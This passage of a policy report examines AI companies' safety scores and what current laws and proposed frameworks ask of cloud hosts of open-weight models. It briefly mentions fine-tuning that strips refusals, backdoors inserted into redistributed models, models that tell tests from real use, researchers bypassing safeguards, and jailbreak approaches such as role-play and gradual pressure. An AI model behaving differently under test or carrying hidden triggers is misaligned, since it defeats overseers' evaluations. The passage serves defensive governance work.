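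OpenAI moved in the other direction and also published more, including its retraining study of gpt-oss. Its safety score then barely changed, from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July. The two cases suggest that a major launch prompts a company to publish safety work, whether the new model is open or closed.

Scores also changed sharply at companies whose mix of open and closed models stayed much the same. DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47 between the two editions, although it kept developing open models. xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. xAI did not answer the survey this time, and the experts criticised gaps in its risk tests and the use of Grok to make sexual images of minors.

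The transparency scores are harder to compare over time, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of their 100 indicators unchanged from 2024. Meta lost 29 points while its flagship was still open. Mistral lost 37, the largest fall among companies scored in both editions. Mistral was known for its open models, but in 2025 the researchers scored it on a closed one, Mistral Medium 3, which may explain part of the fall. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report, though Anthropic did not submit one either and lost only five points.

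Companies have also withdrawn promises regardless of their mix of open and closed models. Anthropic has retreated from its pledge to pause, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped theirs too. Since the four include a company that sells only closed models, competition is a more likely common cause than hedging between open and closed.

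### Size, country and purpose

Size and resources explain the White House scores better than a company's mix of open and closed models does. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The six included closed companies (Anthropic and OpenAI), mixed ones (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and a mainly open one (Meta). Large companies can afford staff to run tests and write reports. Membership also earned some points directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as a way of sharing information about risks.

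The effect of a company's country is just as hard to separate from the effect of its openness, because both mainly open companies in the July index, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese. Chinese companies follow different rules and publish fewer voluntary policies, so the two companies' low scores could reflect their country as much as their openness. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy, which could raise its score in the next edition.

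A company's purpose and customers matter too. Anthropic's founders set it up with safety as a central aim, and it might well have scored highly even if it had released open models. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers need to know how a model was built and tested before they put it in their own products, and they can demand answers in a way that individual users can't.

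The data therefore show only that a mixed company can have one of the best safety records in the industry or one of the worst. The scores don't show that being mixed caused either result, and they are too crude to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. They also leave out hosting, where mixed companies promise the least.

### A study that could do better

A better study would score every closed, open and hosted model a company distributes, instead of scoring the company on its flagship. Researchers would record what the company had promised for each model and whether it kept those promises, so that they could tell a broken promise from one it never made. Where a question makes no sense for a model, such as whether already public weights are protected from theft, they would mark it "not applicable".

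Scoring a cloud company on its flagship model could be badly misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company meets 80% of a set of safety standards for its closed models, 60% for its own open models and 20% for the models it hosts. An index based on its closed flagship would give it 80%. But if 40% of customers' use is of its closed models, 10% of its own open models and 50% of hosted models, the average weighted by use is 48%.

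Scoring every model would also let researchers compare models from the same company, such as Gemma with Gemini, or Muse Spark Open with Muse Wonder. The company's size, country and purpose would be the same for both models, so they could not explain a difference. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in the models' abilities, since a weaker model may reasonably get fewer tests.

Researchers could study changes over time by applying the same questions to archived documents from before and after a company changed its mix of open and closed models. Useful cases would include OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025, Meta's changes in April and August 2026 and Amazon's release of Ergo that December. Comparing these companies with others that did not change their mix in the same months would show how much of any difference came from new laws or general trends.

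Public documents would still not show what companies do in private. To find out more about hosted models, researchers could pick 20 at random from each cloud company's catalogue and ask the company for records of every safety test it ran before offering them. They could then run the same tests on all of these models through each company's own service. If a company refused to share its records, the researchers would at least know how the sampled models it hosts behaved for an ordinary customer.

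## What do laws and proposed standards ask of hosts?

Current laws require very little of a company that only hosts someone else's model. The EU AI Act and the new state laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main safety duties on the company that trained the model or, in some cases, heavily modified it. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add duties for hosts, such as checking who their customers are and removing models linked to misuse, but none is binding.

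To compare the rules, suppose a US cloud company offers customers in Europe and the United States an unmodified, near-frontier Chinese open-weight model, and its developer has published no safety framework for it. The model could be Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is still the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces.

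Z.ai is therefore the provider of GLM-5.2, even though it is a Chinese company. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some other duties, such as keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. They lose these exemptions if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

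For a large enough model, EU law requires much of what a voluntary safety framework would cover. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, including by fining providers and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). But a developer with no staff or assets in Europe would be hard to punish, and an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A recall would depend heavily on hosts agreeing to stop offering the model.

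The open-source exemption is also limited to models whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, with no restrictions based on the user's size. Amazon's Ergo probably doesn't qualify, because larger companies need a separate agreement before they can sell hosted access to it.

### When a host becomes the provider

The Commission treats a cloud company as a model's provider if the company modifies the model in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses the one-third compute rule that Microsoft later adopted in its own framework, and it accepts that few modifications currently meet that threshold. A company whose modification does meet it must document its changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on the full set of duties for such models.

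As Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Commission's compute rule, like Microsoft's version, misses fine-tuning that removes safeguards using little compute. The rule is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that removing a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. But a company that had used almost no compute would have a good defence.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. To decide whether it was the original provider or another company, the Commission may consider who controls the weights, for example when customers fine-tune the model through an online service. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that keeps the weights while its customers fine-tune them might count as the modifier.

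A different rule applies if the developer excludes the EU. Suppose Z.ai clearly barred all distribution and use of GLM-5.2 there, and a US company built the model into a chatbot and sold it to Europeans anyway. The US company would become the model's provider and take on all of a provider's duties. These include summarising the training data, which the company would never have seen, so it would have a strong reason not to sell the chatbot in Europe.

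The Commission's example involves a company that builds the model into a product. It is less clear whether a cloud company that sells access to the model itself would count as a provider. The cloud company would be the first to make the model available in the EU, but it would not have developed the model, which the definition of a provider requires. Its safest course would be to block the model for European customers.

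### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may affect hosts more directly. Gomes writes that it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. A company counts as a manufacturer if it places an AI product on the market, puts its own name on one or substantially modifies one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but not open weights that are part of a commercial offering. Gomes concludes that cloud providers would be liable for foreseeable harm caused by missing or defective safeguards.

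In the GLM-5.2 case, the cloud company charges for access, so the exemption would not protect it. It is less certain whether the company is a manufacturer, because Z.ai developed the model and the model carries Z.ai's name. The risk would be greater if the cloud company sold the model under its own brand. A court would also have to decide what makes a model defective, since one that helps a criminal write attack code may be working as its developer intended. Because liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, it gives a host a reason to test a model but does not require testing.

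### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses.

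Hosting GLM-5.2 does not make the cloud company a frontier developer, and Z.ai may not be one either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a few known models, all closed, appear to have passed California's threshold. If a Z.ai model did pass it but the company earned less than $500 million, Z.ai would not have to publish any risk tests.

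SB 53 is less clear about companies that both train and host models. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for use, modification or copying, which describes hosting well. A frontier developer must publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", and the clause does not specify that the model must be its own. Under a literal reading, a cloud company that had trained one frontier model would have to publish a report on every new frontier model it hosted, while one that had trained none would not have to publish any. Legislators probably did not intend this, since they wrote the duties on frameworks and incidents for the developer's own models.

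The law also widens the gap between a company's safety commitments for its own models and for the ones it hosts. A large frontier developer must now comply with its published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so, which gives its promises about its own models legal force. If the framework leaves out hosted models, checking them remains voluntary.

SB 53 is stricter about marginal risk than some companies' frameworks. A developer may disregard dangerous information its model provides if similar information is already public, but only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model". The developer therefore cannot disregard the information just because an open model also provides it.

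New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Under the Act, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies that only host, deploy or license other developers' models do not qualify, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that the Act covers models that operate in New York even if their developers are elsewhere. A cloud company could therefore bring a model within the Act by running it in New York, without taking on any duties itself.

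Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This duty also falls on developers, so hosting GLM-5.2 would not seem to trigger an audit.

| Law | What the cloud company owes for hosting the unmodified model | What the Chinese developer owes |
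|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No provider duties in the ordinary case | Risk testing and incident reports if the model poses systemic risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Possible compensation after harm | Possible compensation after harm |
| California SB 53 | Nothing, unless the literal reading of "deploy" applies | Basic facts above 10²⁶ operations, and a framework if its revenue also exceeds $500 million |
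| New York RAISE Act | Nothing, if it only hosts | A transparency report above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently nothing | Annual audits from 2028, if it qualifies as a large frontier developer |

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Legislators have acknowledged that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. But lowering the compute threshold would only cover more developers, and would still give hosts no responsibilities.

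### The US federal position

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models covers certain closed models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web. The government can test open models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but a host does not need a good result before selling access to one.

Some members of Congress want restrictions based on where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive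 infrastructure, and building up American open models.

If Congress followed this advice, the cloud company could still sell GLM-5.2 to most customers, but it would probably have to help government contractors show that they were not using it. A model's origin is a poor measure of whether it could help someone carry out an attack, though it may matter for some kinds of security. The restrictions could bar even a weak Chinese translation model, but they would not affect an American open model with the same abilities as GLM-5.2.

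### A risk framework written partly by Z.ai

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for open weights. It sets out a procedure that Z.ai, the developer in the test case, created with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The procedure covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models.

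Developers first consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after fine-tuning. They then compare these dangers with society's ability to withstand them. For example, a model that could help design a pathogen is less dangerous where companies that sell custom DNA must screen orders.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once, including skilled teams that can strip out the safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done so themselves. The framework sorts models into three zones:

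- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model to cause harm. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take protective measures. The developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages.
- **Red:** The developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong here, other organisations have to limit the harm.

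Hosts matter most in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues think that once a developer no longer controls access to a model, distribution platforms and companies that deploy the model should check customers' identities and monitor their use. They also want hosting services to have their own internal governance. If GLM-5.2 were in the yellow zone, the cloud company would have to know who was using it and watch for misuse.

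The framework does not specify which customers hosts should check, how long they should keep records or what test result should make them refuse a model. It also does not specify who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm. Z.ai has an interest in moving work to hosts, although the framework treats the developer's governance as the foundation.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered broader access through an online service, and published the weights after further safety evaluations. This gave some defenders a head start, but Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards in most of their attempts.

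### Tiered release

An earlier proposal would make this kind of caution a general rule. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. More capable models would need stronger evidence, and some would be available only to approved users. The paper also warns against treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others.

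*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that partial access during a staged release also lets developers watch for unexpected uses and revise their plans before they publish the weights.

A cloud company is well placed to run the model during those early stages. It would need to keep the weights secure, admit only approved users and tell the developer about any misuse it found. Özcan and colleagues put infrastructure and platform providers in the same group as developers and investors, because all of them help create and distribute AI systems.

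The main weakness is that tiers work best before a model is published. In the test case, anyone can already download GLM-5.2. The cloud company could still apply tiers to its own service, for example by giving vetted security firms full access and other customers a filtered version.

### Safety cards that record a model's origin and changes

Hosts also need to know what they are distributing. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 75% included specific safety information and 21% had an acceptable use policy. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

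Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. Its section on the model's origin covers the base model, any merging or distillation, and less direct influences, such as training on text generated by another company's model. The card also records how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether people or another AI system judged its answers.

The section of the card most useful to a host covers observed behaviour. In it, the developer reports how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and gradual pressure over a long conversation, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. Anyone who significantly changes the model must repeat these tests and update or replace the card, because the original results may no longer apply.

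A cloud company could require a completed card before listing a model and check some of the answers itself. Chae and colleagues also suggest that platforms provide a way to report misuse, restrict or remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse, and make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading. They designed the template with Hugging Face in mind but think it would also work for Google Model Garden and Amazon Bedrock.

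A card's reliability depends on the company that fills it in. Developers may choose tests their models do well on, and even a card filled in honestly can list a serious risk as "not tested". Chae and colleagues recommend outside audits and verification by platforms as partial remedies. In the test case, the cloud company would at least have to ask Z.ai for the missing information, and could refuse to list the model without it.

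### Liability for commercial distributors

Gomes would rely more on financial incentives. Gomes proposes that lawmakers make companies that commercially distribute open-weight models bear "proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms". The proposal builds on the logic of the EU directive but does not prescribe particular tests, so a host would decide how to reduce the risk and would pay if it did too little.

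How well this works depends on what "proportionate" means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage, an expected damage of $500,000. A $100,000 programme of tests and filters would halve the risk and so prevent $250,000 of expected damage. A host that is liable for all the damage has a reason to pay for the programme. If a court would assign it only 20% of the damage, the programme saves it $50,000, which is less than the programme costs, so the host is better off taking the risk. The host's share has to exceed 40% before the programme pays for itself.

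Liability is also limited if a catastrophe costs more than the host is worth, or if victims cannot show which copy of a model an attacker used. Gomes recognises that liability does little about non-commercial misuse, and combines it with other measures, including chips that could prove what is running on them.

### Can a host answer for a model it did not train?

A host of an open-weight model usually cannot see how the developer trained it. Casper and colleagues explain that people often modify and redistribute open models many times, sometimes in several countries. Any of these people could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to Tse and colleagues. It would be unfair to punish a host for a hidden fault that no reasonable test could have found.

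However, testing can reveal many important faults. CAISI needed only the published weights to show that GLM-5.2 would help write exploits. A fair rule would hold a host responsible for what competent testing could reveal and leave the developer responsible for the training.

Another objection is that users can get the model elsewhere. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored services. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey was about office workers, not attackers, but it shows how easily people get around a ban.

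This objection is strongest for models small enough to run on a laptop. The largest models need hardware that many attackers lack, so a host's controls have more effect on the models likely to be most dangerous. The objection is also stronger against delisting than against monitoring, because the host can still observe customers who stay on a monitored service.

The most serious concern is that a few cloud companies would decide which models the world can use. Gomes cites research that found that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and that the United States and China together have almost as many regions with AI chips as all other countries combined. If the large American cloud companies rejected a model, users in many countries would have few other places to run it. A company that sells its own models could also remove a competitor's and call it a safety decision. Amazon, for instance,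 would have a commercial reason to judge Ergo's rivals harshly.

Hosts could reduce this danger by publishing their tests and thresholds in advance, applying them to their own models too, and letting an outside body review disputed removals. Gomes proposes similar protections against the misuse of chip controls, including approval by several parties and public records of each decision. Few small hosts can afford specialists in biological weapons, but they could rely on shared results from government institutes. Lawmakers could also limit the strictest duties to hosts above a certain revenue, as California does for developers.

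### What a host can do on its own service

The cloud company in the test case controls its own service, but it cannot change how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 or recall copies from other people's computers. It can start by testing the model before offering it and comparing the results with the thresholds it uses for its own frontier models, so that a dangerous ability counts equally whoever trained the model. It should repeat the relevant tests when it adds tools, such as the ability to run code, because these can make the same weights more dangerous.

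If the company runs the model as a managed service, it can also monitor how customers use the model. To protect their privacy, it could keep only the exchanges that an automated system flags, and store more only for models with especially dangerous abilities. When it finds a serious way around the safeguards, it can warn Z.ai and other hosts, using a shared severity scale if companies ever agree on one.

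The company could restrict a model without banning it. It could turn filters on by default and remove them only for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It could also bar customers from using its fine-tuning service to remove the model's refusals. It would then delist the model only if tests or misuse reports showed that these measures were not enough. The company should say in advance what would lead to delisting, so that customers can plan for it and managers find it harder to ignore a bad result.

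Most of these measures work only if the host runs the model itself. A host should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before listing a model's weights than before offering the same model as a managed service.
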